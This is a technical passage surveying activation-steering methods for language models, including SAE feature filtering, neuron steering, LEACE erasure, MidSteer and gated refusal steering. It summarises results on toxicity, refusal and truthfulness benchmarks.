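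Removing features with low output scores improved steering. When the researchers kept only features with scores of at least 0.9, the average number of a feature's own 20 tokens in a short generated text rose from about 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Removing the same number of features at random had no such effect. Part of the gain is built into the test, which counts the same 20 tokens that define the output score.

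A better test used concepts from AxBench, a benchmark on which SAEs had earlier done badly. Another language model judged whether each answer expressed the concept, read fluently and followed the instruction, and the researchers combined the three scores, each from 0 to 2, into one average. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B:

| Features used | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All, as the benchmark's creators reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
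| All, in the repeat experiment | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.1, in the repeat experiment | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold gain from filtering, but they compare their scores with the benchmark's original figures. In their repeat of the experiment, unfiltered features already scored higher than those figures, perhaps because they drew different instructions or because the judging model is unstable. Compared with these unfiltered results, filtering improved the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The filtered averages also leave out the concepts whose features failed the test, and someone who wanted to steer towards one of those concepts would have to find another direction. The check is still worth doing every time because it takes only one run of the model per feature.

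Even the words that a feature promotes may not reveal its effect. *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026) describes two features from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. Both were active on similar passages about green and promoted similar words. When the researchers asked a model for the colour of grass, suppressing the first feature changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the second did not change it. The second feature was connected mainly to later features for the hexadecimal codes that specify colours on web pages. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, suppressing this feature changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

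To test whether such connections help in general, Goel and colleagues assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, with only one feature in each group that would change the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group. A perfect ranking scores 0, and guessing averages 0.5. The model scored 0.457 when given only the passages that activated each feature, 0.446 when also given the promoted words, and 0.355 when the connections to later features were added as well. Ten groups is a small sample, and the researchers present the work as preliminary. But the score of 0.457 suggests that the passages on which most automatic descriptions are based give very little information about which of several similar features will steer.

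### When a label holds at only one strength

Researchers who test a feature by steering usually test it alone and at one strength. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) varied the strength, steered with several features together, and compared the results with those from random directions. They worked mainly with Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that tends to answer personal questions by pointing out that it is an AI.

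One feature had the label "AI self-disclaimer", based on the passages that activated it most. Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained a disclaimer. Steering with the feature at a strength of 1,000, about two-thirds of the average length of an activation, reduced that rate to zero. If the label described the feature's effect, a positive strength should have kept the rate high. At 500, the model wrote in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, although only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. In Gemma-2-2B, steering with a similar feature at a strength of −200 replaced the disclaimer with a collective "we", and those answers were coherent by every measure.

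Hewitt had used an optimiser to construct a direction that did different things at different strengths. These features came from ordinary SAEs, so the problem can arise without anyone deliberately creating it. It is unclear how common the problem is. A test of the 50 top-ranked Qwen features found no further coherent switches, but it had little chance of finding one because the writing had usually started to deteriorate by the time a push was strong enough to change the style.

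Features can also have effects together that none has alone. Suppressing any one of three features left the model able to write a recipe or explain how to change a tyre. In 7 of 72 answers, suppressing all three produced sentences with placeholders where the content should be. To check whether the amount of distortion was responsible, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen distorted the activations equally in random directions. This produced placeholders in only 6 of 2,400 answers. Someone who steers with a hundred features should therefore test them together, even if each worked properly alone.

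The study also found that the usual checks for broken text, which look for loops and unusual lengths, can miss a loss of vocabulary. In some settings, they detected no breakdown even though the variety of the model's vocabulary had fallen to a third of normal. Some earlier reports of coherent steering may therefore have overstated how coherent the text was.

### Predicting the strength and the side effects

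Trying every feature at every strength is slow, so researchers have looked for properties of the SAE that predict how a feature will steer. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured the smallest strength at which a feature raised a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points on 100 safety-related prompts. They compared this strength with how crowded the feature's decoder direction was, meaning how similar it was to the nearest other decoder directions.

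Features in crowded areas generally needed less strength. If two directions of length 1 have a cosine similarity of c, adding α of one also pushes about αc along the other, so neighbouring features that also promote refusal add to the effect. The correlation between crowding and required strength was −0.55 in Gemma-2-9B at layer 20, −0.29 in Gemma-2-2B at the same layer, and about −0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B. The correlation disappeared in the deepest layer that Khan and colleagues tested in Gemma-2-2B. In Qwen3-8B, crowding predicted whether a feature could reach the threshold, but not how much strength it would need.

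Even the best of these correlations only helps to choose which features to try first. Crowding explained almost none of the variation in the actual strengths, so finding the strength a feature needs still takes trials. The refusal detector also caught only 57.5% of refusals, which probably made the required strengths look higher than they were.

Crowding may also cause side effects, because a push that spreads to neighbouring features can affect things the user wanted to leave alone. Khan and colleagues did not measure side effects, but Duan did, for 300 features in each of four models. For each feature, Duan added one unit of its direction at the last token of many short Wikipedia passages. Duan measured stability, which is how consistently the push changed the scores of possible next words in the same direction. Duan also measured collateral spread, which is how many other features changed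 at a later layer for a given size of effect.

Duan then tried to predict both from information available before steering, including the crowding of a direction, how often the feature was active alongside others, and which words its direction promoted. The predictions were better than ones based only on how often or how strongly each feature was active. When Duan used them to choose features and tested these on new passages, the results varied by model:

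| Model | More stable | Less collateral spread |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | Yes | Yes |
| Pythia-70M | Yes | Not confirmed |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No clear gain | Yes |
| Gemma-2-2B | No clear gain | Yes |

The most useful predictor also differed between models. It was crowding in GPT-2-small and, for collateral spread in Pythia-70M, the effect on word scores. Someone moving to a new model would therefore have to steer with a sample of its features and fit the prediction again. It is also worth checking separately for side effects when a feature needs little strength because it has many close neighbours, at least until someone measures required strength and side effects on the same features.

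### Steering with single neurons

In November 2026, in research for the Anthropic Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap challenged the assumption behind all this work on SAEs that a trained dictionary of directions is worth having. They steered open models with the fixed vectors that MLP neurons add to the residual stream, instead of an SAE's decoder directions, and found that these vectors worked about as well as trained methods. As detectors of harmful text, neurons usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but better than searches by keyword or similarity.

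A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons using the passages that activated each one most, automatic descriptions of it, and its J-lens reading. The post *an exploration of the j lens* explains that the J-lens estimates how adding a small vector at one layer would change the activations at a later one. It therefore gives information about a neuron's effect on the output, which matters for the same reason as an SAE feature's output score. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B contributed the name "John" on prompts about both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but the automatic description of when it was active didn't mention John.

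Other recent work weakens the case against neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that researchers can describe neurons concisely and predict when the neurons will be active. Neurons may also be more convenient across layers. A neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, according to Shone and Dunlap, whereas the Qwen team had to train a separate SAE for each layer.

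Since neurons steer only about as well as SAE features, a team that already has a good SAE loses nothing by using it. But anyone who proposes to train a new SAE just for steering needs to justify the training. Steering with neurons avoids that training, though it still requires changing the model's activations while it runs. Clamping a neuron takes the same form as clamping an SAE feature, with the neuron's current activation in place of z(h).

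## What must be known about each input before its features can be set?

Steering can use three kinds of knowledge: labels for the example texts used to find a direction, the feature's current value for the input the model is processing, and its desired value. Researchers collect the labels once, but the current and desired values can change with every prompt.

Suppose two messages have formality values of 2 and 8, and the target for both is 10. Adding a fixed 8 to each value gives 10 and 16. Clamping sets both to 10, but it requires measuring each message's current value first.

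If we know only that the two values average 5, we can add 5 to both. This gives 7 and 13, each 3 away from the target of 10, and no other fixed push has a smaller average squared error. The root-mean-square error left by the best fixed push equals the standard deviation of the starting values, so reading each value helps more when the starting values are more spread out.

The knowledge required also depends on whether the goal is a fixed level of formality or a change in it. If the goal is to make every reply somewhat more formal than it would have been, the same adjustment is right for both messages, and nobody needs to know the starting value for either.

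### Moving only the inputs that need it

Sometimes the present value is simply a class, such as toxic or non-toxic. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, made knowledge of this class part of their definition of steering. Their steering function changes an activation h only if the text belongs to the source class, the one to move away from:

s(h) = Wh + b if φ = source

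s(h) = h if φ = target

Here φ is a function that assigns each text to one of the two classes, W is a table of weights and b is a fixed vector. Singh and colleagues asked which W and b change the activations least, on average, while giving both classes the same average activation. The answer is a plain shift. If μₛ is the average of the source class and μₜ that of the target class, then

h′ = h + (μₜ − μₛ).

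This is the difference of averages again, but with φ as a condition for using it.

They also derived a version that matches how the activations vary around their averages. If Σₛ and Σₜ are the covariance matrices of the two classes, this version is

h′ = μₜ + W(h − μₛ), with W = Σₛ^(−1/2) (Σₛ^(1/2) Σₜ Σₛ^(1/2))^(1/2) Σₛ^(−1/2).

With a single number instead of a list, W is the target class's standard deviation divided by the source's. Suppose casual messages average 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and formal ones average 8 with a standard deviation of 2. A casual message at 3 is one standard deviation above the casual average. The plain shift moves it to 9, while shifting with rescaling moves it to 10, one standard deviation above the formal average.

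In practice, nobody has φ for a new text, so for their fairness tests Singh and colleagues replaced it with a small neural network that predicted gender from the activation. The network was 96.8% accurate on held-out data, so it would mislabel about 32 in every 1,000 biographies. The method then fails to move a man's biography labeled female, and it moves a woman's biography labeled male by a full shift in the wrong direction, past the women's average.

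The task was to predict which of 28 professions a person had from a short biography. The researchers moved the biographies labelled male towards the female class, then trained a profession classifier on the resulting data. They measured how much the classifier's success at recognising each profession differed between men and women. For comparison, they included *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023), a method that needs no label for new inputs. The table shows this gender gap, with the accuracy on professions in brackets.

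| Model | Unchanged | LEACE | Shift | Shift and rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.155 (79.9%) | 0.137 (79.7%) | 0.141 (79.7%) | 0.093 (78.5%) |
| GPT-2 | 0.168 (67.6%) | 0.093 (67.0%) | 0.094 (67.0%) | 0.070 (66.0%) |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.143 (78.6%) | 0.133 (79.5%) | 0.139 (79.7%) | 0.085 (78.3%) |

The shift, which depends on the gender classifier, did no better than LEACE, which doesn't. The large improvement came from rescaling.

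That improvement may not carry over to steering a language model. The profession classifier was trained on activations that had already been changed, so it could adapt to them, whereas the later layers of a language model stay as they are. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) repeated the comparison with classifiers trained only on the original activations. Rescaling then did worse than the plain shift in all three models. For BERT, it lowered profession accuracy from 78.2% to 74.0% and widened the gender gap from 0.109 to 0.154.

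To make GPT-2 Large write less toxic text, Singh and colleagues replaced φ with an even simpler rule. At each step, they moved the activation only if it was closer to the toxic average than to the non-toxic one, which worked better than a trained classifier. They also tried moving every activation, which gives some idea of how much φ helps. An automatic tool scored 25 completions of each prompt for toxicity, and the table gives the highest score for each prompt, averaged across prompts. It also gives the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text, which measures how badly the model predicts ordinary writing.

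| Method | Activations moved | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.39 | 22.6 |
| Shift | Closer to toxic | 0.33 | 22.7 |
| Shift | All | 0.28 | 23.7 |
| Shift and rescaling | Closer to toxic | 0.29 | 24.2 |
| Shift and rescaling | All | 0.17 | 54.0 |

The method with rescaling needs the condition. Without it, toxicity falls the most, but the model becomes much worse at predicting ordinary text, probably because the rescaling fits toxic activations and distorts the others. Dropping the condition does less harm with the plain shift. Moving every activation reduced toxicity further than moving only some, but it raised perplexity by about 1 and made the generated text somewhat less fluent. The comparison used a single strength, so a stronger selective shift might have done equally well. Still, a fixed vector that ignores the input performed about as well as the selective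 method with rescaling.

### Erasing a feature without a label

LEACE removes a feature, rather than setting it to a chosen level, so that no linear classifier can recover it from the changed activations. Belrose and colleagues proved that this happens exactly when every class has the same average activation. Equal averages are enough because, with the usual training losses, a linear classifier can't do better on the real activations than it would on the class averages alone. If those averages are equal, the classifier gets the same input for every class and can't distinguish the classes.

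Many changes would achieve this, including setting every activation to zero. LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, on average, among all methods that apply one matrix and one fixed vector to every input. For a feature with two classes, the formula comes down to

h′ = h − t(h)δ, with t(h) = w·(h − μ) / (w·δ).

Here δ is the difference of averages, μ is the average of all activations, and w is the tilted direction of an ideal probe. LEACE therefore measures the feature along w and changes the activation along δ, which fits the earlier finding that the best direction for detecting a feature is often not the best for changing it.

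In the two-number example from the section on probes, δ was (2, 0), w was proportional to (5, −4), and the second number reflected length. If the two classes are equally common, μ lies halfway between their averages, at (2, 1). For the message at (1.5, 2), t(h) is −6.5 / 10 = −0.65, so LEACE adds 0.65 × (2, 0) and the message ends at (2.8, 2). Its new first number, 2.8, is the value one would predict from the message's length alone. Researchers need labels to estimate μ, δ and w, but they can then apply the formula to the activation of any new message without knowing whether that message is formal.

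In a follow-up post for EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, Belrose (2023) asked how much smaller the change could be if the true label were known for every input. With two equally common classes, the best method adds half of δ to every member of the lower class and subtracts half of δ from every member of the higher one. In the example, the message would move to (2.5, 2) if it were casual and to (0.5, 2) if it were formal. Averaged over all messages, the squared size of the change is 1 with true labels and 1.36 with ordinary LEACE. Knowing the label therefore makes the change smaller in this example, but erasure is possible without it.

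EleutherAI researchers also worked out the intermediate case, in which the method may use any function of the activation but not the label. The best change then depends on the expected label given the activation, which is in effect the probability that the message is formal. The main difficulty is estimating that probability, and the post suggests training a neural network for this if enough data is available.

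An edit that uses the true label can reveal that label. Suppose a feature takes only whole-number values, and the class averages differ by 0.6. Adding 0.3 to one class and subtracting 0.3 from the other makes the averages equal, so a linear classifier fails. But every value in one class now ends in .3, and every value in the other ends in .7. In preliminary experiments, Belrose found that networks trained from scratch on such data often recovered the label better than networks trained on the original data. Ordinary LEACE can't add information about the label this way because it uses only the activation.

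Results from Simai and colleagues fit this warning. Before any change, new classifiers could recover the gender of the person in a biography from 78.1% of Llama-2-7B's activations. After steering towards the other gender, this rose to 93.8% for the plain shift and 99.3% for activation addition, probably because the direction of the push depended on the original gender. This matters most to someone who wants to hide an attribute from a system that can learn. A language model with fixed weights cannot adapt to such traces, so Belrose expects the version with true labels to be most useful for such models.

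Erasing a feature is also not always desirable. Singh and colleagues point out that a model that can no longer tell toxic text from non-toxic text might produce more toxic text. Erasure sets the feature to the same neutral average for every input, so a developer who wants only non-toxic text needs to push the feature towards the non-toxic side.

### Replacing one feature with another

A simple way to replace a feature with its opposite is to reflect the activation h. If s is a direction of length 1, then h − (s·h)s removes the component along s, and h − 2(s·h)s reverses it. A component of 8 becomes 0 under the first formula and −8 under the second. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) proved in *MidSteer* that LEACE reduces to the first formula when the activations average zero, vary equally in every direction and have uncorrelated coordinates.

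Reflection also turns −8 into 8, so an input that already has the desired feature loses it. Gaintseva and colleagues showed this with SDXL, an image generator, by steering it to replace horses with motorcycles. All three methods they tried turned prompts for horses into pictures of motorcycles. But when the prompt already asked for a motorcycle, ordinary reflection and a version that used the full LEACE correction made the pictures look like horses. An automatic score for how well these pictures matched "motorcycle" fell from 70.7 without steering to 52.9 with ordinary reflection and 53.3 with the LEACE version.

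One solution would be a function like φ that leaves motorcycle prompts alone. MidSteer avoids the need for one by applying the same formula to every input:

h′ = h + t(h)(c₂ − c₁)

Here c₁ and c₂ describe how the activation varies with the source and target concepts (horse and motorcycle), and t(h) measures how strongly the source concept is present, much as in LEACE. A horse prompt has a large t(h), so the formula exchanges a large amount of "horse" for "motorcycle". A motorcycle prompt should have a t(h) near zero, so the formula should barely change its activation, and the prompt's score stayed at 70.7. Setting c₂ to zero gives LEACE, because the formula then removes the source concept without adding the target.

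Gaintseva and colleagues estimated these quantities from 1,000 samples for the pair of concepts and 50,000 general samples. They also tried to replace toxicity with helpfulness in Llama-2-7B-chat. At a strength of 5, MidSteer lowered the toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281, left the helpfulness score at 0.117, and barely changed the model's answers on four unrelated concepts. Ordinary reflection at the same strength raised toxicity slightly, to 0.380, and reduced the score for unrelated concepts from 8.46 to 3.11. Extra strength alone was therefore not enough to make ordinary reflection work, though MidSteer was also still some way from removing toxicity.

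All of these formulas are linear, apart from a constant, so they may miss features that the model represents in a more complicated way. Simai and colleagues trained a pair of neural networks for that case. The encoder e converts an activation into a code of 512 numbers, and the training penalises any statistical dependence between this code and the feature. The decoder d rebuilds the activation from the code together with the feature's value, c. Training requires a label for each example. Afterwards, the user can give the decoder a different value, c′:

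h′ = d(e(h), c′)

In principle, this solves the problem of the two messages. The encoder removes the current value, whether 2 or 8, and the decoder puts in the value the user asks for. The result is provably exact under ideal conditions. These include that the decoder rebuilds activations perfectly, the code contains nothing about the feature, and the rest of the content is statistically independent of the feature.

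With real text the method failed at first. When Simai and colleagues replaced the activations of Qwen2.5-7B at every token, perplexity rose from 3.44 to 2,807. Rebuilding the activations without steering caused the same damage, so imperfect reconstruction was to blame. They therefore kept the original activation and added only the difference between two reconstructions:

h′ = h + β[d(e(h), c′) − d(e(h), c)]

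This makes the text readable again, but it brings back the need for the present value, c, which the first formula didn't use. For toxicity, every activation was treated as toxic and moved towards non-toxic, so c never had to be predicted.

They then compared methods at settings where the text stayed about equally close to the topic of the prompt:

| Method | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.163 | 3.44 |
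| Difference of averages | 0.095 | 3.74 |
| Activation addition | 0.076 | 4.03 |
| Shift and rescaling | 0.078 | 3.94 |
| Encoder and decoder | 0.074 | 3.81 |

The encoder and decoder had the best toxicity score, but activation addition, which needs neither the present value nor a second network, scored almost the same with slightly higher perplexity. At stronger settings, the encoder and decoder had a clearer advantage in toxicity, with similar perplexity. A fixed vector therefore provides most of the benefit when the goal is as simple as moving all text away from toxicity.

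### Steering without any labels

Visual Sparse Steering uses no labelled examples or contrasting prompts, whereas every method described so far uses them at some point, if only to choose an SAE feature. Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, applied it to CLIP, a model that classifies pictures by matching them with short descriptions. They trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's activations for unlabelled images. For each new image, they multiplied the values of all the active features by the same number and added the resulting change to the activation.

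No one chooses a feature, because the method strengthens whatever is already there. Chatzoudis and colleagues showed that this has a simple geometric meaning. Apart from the autoencoder's reconstruction error and a final step that restores the activation's original length, the change is

h′ = h + α(h − μ),

where μ is roughly the average activation. Each image moves further from the average, which exaggerates whatever makes it distinctive. If one treated the two messages in the same way, with an average formality of 5 and α at 0.5, their values would go from 2 and 8 to 0.5 and 9.5. The casual message would become more casual and the formal one more formal. This can help a classifier, but it is no use to someone who wants both at 10.

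With an autoencoder trained on the right kind of images, the method raised CLIP's accuracy on all nine datasets. The gain was largest on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, where accuracy rose from 64.0% to 68.1%, and was only about one percentage point on a set of bird species.

Chatzoudis and colleagues used extra information to test how much better the method could be if it strengthened only the useful features. For each picture, they looked up 50 similar ones and used the true labels of those 50 to work out which features to strengthen and which to weaken. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 21.4 points, to 85.4%.

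That figure overstates the value of knowing which features matter. Steering with CLIP's own guesses instead of the true labels still gave 79.1% accuracy, and steering with the true labels but no autoencoder gave 84.1%. A second image model had chosen the similar pictures, so some of the gain probably came from what that model could recognise. The true labels made more difference for the birds, where accuracy was 55.1% without steering, 57.0% with guessed labels and 61.9% with true ones. CLIP's guesses are less reliable for the birds, and knowledge of the task is harder to replace there.

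### Reading a value and choosing one

The methods differ most in where they get the present value and the desired value.

| Method | Labelled examples | Present value | Desired value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector | Usually | Not used | Not used |
| Clamped SAE feature | Often, to choose the feature | Encoder computes it | User supplies it |
| Shift for one class only | Yes | Classifier or distance estimates it | One class for all inputs |
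| LEACE | Yes | Formula computes it | Neutral average for all inputs |
| LEACE with true labels | Yes | User supplies it | Neutral average for all inputs |
| MidSteer | Yes | Formula computes it | One concept for all inputs |
| Decoder, full replacement | Yes | Encoder removes it | User supplies it |
| Decoder, added difference | Yes | User supplies or assumes it | User supplies it |
| Visual Sparse Steering | No | SAE computes it | Not used |

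Steering therefore does not always require someone to know the feature's value for each input. Steering with a fixed vector ignores the value, which makes its results uneven. Most of the other methods use the value but compute it from the activation, so they need access to the model's internals instead of a person who knows the value. For example, an SAE encoder can measure the formality of an unlabelled message, but only if it receives the model's activation for that message.

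The reading can also be wrong. For instance, the SAE feature for slang described earlier was inactive on 76% of slang tokens. Clamping it to 10 would add the full amount to each of those tokens, as if they contained no slang. Gates that decide at run time whether to steer depend on the same kind of reading, so they can have the same errors.

The desired value is a different problem, because the activation doesn't contain it. The formulas either take it as given or, like Visual Sparse Steering, do without it. The experiments mostly avoid the problem by using the same target for every input. For example, every completion should be non-toxic, every biography should move to the same gender, and every horse should become a motorcycle. A developer can choose such a target once, before any prompt arrives, and many safety uses are of this type.

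For someone who writes to both judges and flatmates, the desired level of formality depends on who will receive the message. The prompt may identify the recipient, or only the user may know. Either way, a person, a written rule or another model has to turn that information into a number before the feature can be clamped.

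## Can the missing feature value be estimated while the model runs?

A fixed steering vector pushes every input by the same amount, although some inputs need no steering and others need more than the vector provides. The model's activations often contain enough information to tell these inputs apart. A gate uses them to set the size of the push:

h′ = h + g(h)αv

The activation stays the same when g(h) is 0 and receives the full steering shift when g(h) is 1. The gate serves the same purpose as Singh and colleagues' function φ, but nobody has to supply the correct class for each text.

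### Deciding whether to steer

Adding a refusal vector to every prompt makes a model refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones. To avoid this, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, added a switch. They ran 4,050 harmful prompts and as many harmless ones through a model, averaged the activations over the tokens of each prompt, and took the direction along which these averages varied most. They call this direction the condition vector, c. Leaving out a small adjustment, the rule is

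g(h) = 1 if sim(h, h_c) > θ, and 0 otherwise.

Here h_c is the part of h that lies along c, and θ is a threshold. The similarity, sim, is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If h is (3, 4) and c is (1, 0), then h_c is (3, 0) and the similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, steering would turn on, and the refusal vector would stay on for the rest of the answer.

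A search over the training prompts chooses the layer, the similarity threshold, and whether to steer above or below it. For Hermes 2 Pro, an open 8-billion-parameter model, the search chose layer 7 and steering when similarity to the condition vector was below 0.048. Harmful prompts were therefore less similar to the vector than the other prompts were. The method works in either direction, as long as the threshold separates the two groups.

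Lee and colleagues tested the method on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts that they had not used to build it. The table shows refusal rates with and without steering.

| Model | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat 1.8B | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT 7B | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

For comparison, Llama 2 Chat 13B, which Meta had trained to be safe, refused 88.4% of the harmful prompts and 3.0% of the harmless ones. The harmless prompts for training and testing came from the same collection of everyday instructions, so the results provide little evidence about borderline cases, such as an innocent question about poisons.

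Conditions can also be combined, for example to refuse anything about hate speech or legal advice. They can be reversed too, so that the model refuses everything except one subject. Reversing worked better when the permitted subject was hate speech than when it was legal opinions, because prompts about legal opinions are more similar to prompts on other subjects. The same problem would affect any gate whose two groups of inputs overlap.

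A switch gives a prompt just over the threshold the same push as one far over it. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, used a logistic probe as the gate instead, setting g(h) to the probability that the probe computes. If the probe gives a token a 0.9 probability of coming from toxic text, the token receives 90% of the push. Each steered layer has its own probe, and the gate works with any steering method. If T(h) is the activation that the method would produce, the gated version is

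h′ = (1 − g(h))h + g(h)T(h).

The researchers trained the probes on only 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences. They averaged the activations over each sentence because they had no labels for which words made a sentence toxic. They then reduced each average to five numbers, because with thousands of numbers and only 64 examples, a probe could separate the groups by chance. A probe that cannot separate the groups gives every token a probability of about 0.5, which amounts to ordinary steering at half strength.

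To compare methods, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues chose the strength that reduced toxicity most without raising perplexity by more than 5% or lowering the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by more than 3%. These are the toxicity scores on prompts designed to provoke toxic answers:

| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
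| Difference of averages | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| Conditional Activation Steering | 11.5% | 14.1% | 11.1% |
| Difference of averages with probe gate | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |

A gate that leaves harmless text alone lets the user steer toxic text more strongly for the same overall damage. In the largest model, the gate's advantage over the switch was small. Conditional Activation Steering left the MMLU score unchanged at about 74%, while steering with the probe gate lowered it to 73.0%.

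In a harmless example, the researchers steered a model away from bananas. Without a gate, steering with the difference of averages turned the opening of a fairy tale about an old man into programming notes. With the gate, the model continued the story about the old man and his children, even at twice the strength. In a story about a monkey, the gated model avoided bananas but wrote nonsense about text files, so the gate didn't prevent damage when steering was active.

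The researchers also tried training the gate and the steering method together. When they rewarded the system only for making toxic activations resemble harmless ones, the gates moved close to 1 on every input, so they had to add a penalty for changing the activations of harmless sentences. Building a useful gate therefore requires examples of what to leave alone as well as examples of what to change.

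### Choosing a direction for each input

Changing the strength of one vector isn't enough if different inputs call for different behaviour. A safe answer to a request for help with hacking is a refusal, but a safe answer to a question about investments might recommend a financial adviser. Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Steer*, gave each input its own vector. For a training input, they added one ending that showed the desired behaviour and another that showed the undesired behaviour, and subtracted the resulting activations:

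z = h⁺ − h⁻

This requires someone to write the right pair of endings for each input, which nobody can do for a message that has yet to arrive. The researchers therefore trained a small network N to predict z from h₀, the activation at the last token of the original prompt. During training they minimised the squared distance between N(h₀) and z. At run time the rule is

h′ = h + αN(h₀).

The network has two layers and 100 hidden units. For the safety task, it read layer 30 and steered layer 15. It can read a later layer than it steers because the model finishes processing the prompt before generating the first token.

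The test used LLaVA-v1.5, a model that answers questions about images, and 1,531 queries whose images contained a harmful or sensitive request. The researchers trained on 80% of the queries and tested on the rest. The unsafe score in the table is the share of answers that another model judged unsafe, averaged over several cut-offs. The next column gives the share of answers to legal, financial and health questions that recommended a human expert.

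| Steering vector | Unsafe score | Recommends an expert | Quality (0–9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.276 | 0.250 | 6.92 |
| Average, refusal examples only | 0.089 | 0.276 | 6.42 |
| Average, both kinds of example | 0.161 | 0.329 | 6.61 |
| Predicted for each input | 0.082 | 0.395 | 6.56 |
| Computed from the right endings | 0.094 | 0.382 | 6.49 |

An average vector could work well for refusals or fairly well for expert recommendations, while the predicted vector worked for both. The differences are small, though. The expert scores correspond to counts out of 76 answers, so the predicted vector would lead the average of both kinds by five answers.

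Parekh and colleagues found a clearer advantage for the predicted vector when they asked the model whether an object was in a picture. An average vector makes little sense for this task because the correction depends on the object and the picture. On the hardest set of questions, accuracy was 77.0% without steering, 76.2% with the average vector and 79.2% with the predicted one. Vectors computed from the right and wrong answers to each question raised accuracy to only 83.4%, even though they used the correct answer.

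Another approach, which avoids training a network, is to prepare several directions and select among them based on the activation. *IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds on Inference-Time Intervention, which shifts the outputs of selected attention heads towards truthful answers. For each head, *IDEEA* divides the outputs for true answers into a few clusters of similar activations, does the same for false answers, and pairs each false cluster with a true one. Each pair gives a direction from the centre of the false cluster to the centre of the true one, and the method chooses the pairing whose directions agree most with each other. Six clusters of each kind allow 720 possible pairings, few enough to check them all.

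When the model runs, one version of the method finds the cluster centre nearest to the head's output x and uses the direction of that pair. The other version chooses the direction v with the smallest component at right angles to x, which makes

‖v − (v·x / x·x)x‖

as small as possible. It is meant to keep more of what the head had already computed, such as the topic of the question. Both then apply the usual shift, x′ = x + ασv.

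Wang and colleagues tested the method on TruthfulQA and scored it by multiplying the share of true answers by the share of informative ones, so that a model couldn't score well by declining to answer. The table gives the results for the right-angle version. Spectral editing, which they also tested, applies the same matrices to every input.

| Model | No steering | Inference-Time Intervention | Spectral editing | IDEEA |
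|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.567 | 0.509 | 0.873 | 0.785 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.706 | 0.752 | 0.835 | 0.792 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.777 | 0.810 | 0.785 | 0.798 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.689 | 0.681 | 0.727 | 0.815 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.585 | 0.770 | 0.749 | 0.749 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.279 | 0.463 | 0.271 | 0.572 |

The average improvement over no steering was 34.2% for IDEEA and 17.4% for spectral editing, but most of that difference comes from Gemma 2 2B, where the score started very low and doubled. Across the other five models, the averages were about 20% for IDEEA and 21% for spectral editing. Comparing IDEEA with Inference-Time Intervention is more informative, because both methods shift the outputs of selected heads and differ mainly in how they choose the direction. Choosing a direction for each input, as IDEEA does, helped on four of the six models. It also made refusals rarer. For example,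 Llama 2 7B refused in 8% of its answers with IDEEA and 31% with Inference-Time Intervention.

Matching each activation to its nearest true cluster and nearest false cluster separately, rather than to the nearest fixed pair, gave lower scores on all six models.

### Choosing which tokens to steer

Even when a whole answer needs steering, some of its tokens may not. An obvious comparison for any gate that selects tokens is one that knows nothing about them. In July 2026, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, steered each token with probability p, regardless of what it was:

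h′ = h + mαv, where m is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise

They built v from the ten SAE features that differed most between texts with the behaviour and neutral texts. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering a random half of the tokens kept over 95% of the toxicity reduction from steering all of them. When they tried to add fear or sadness to neutral text, steering 70% of the tokens kept over 75% of the effect. In Gemma 2 2B, perplexity and repetition both rose as they steered more tokens, so steering fewer also improved the writing.

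A likely reason is that steering one token also affects later ones. It changes the text they follow, and they take information from the steered token through attention. If the first half of a sentence has turned polite, the model is likely to finish it politely without further steering. The best steering strength also rose as the researchers steered fewer tokens, which suggests that stronger steering can partly make up for steering fewer tokens.

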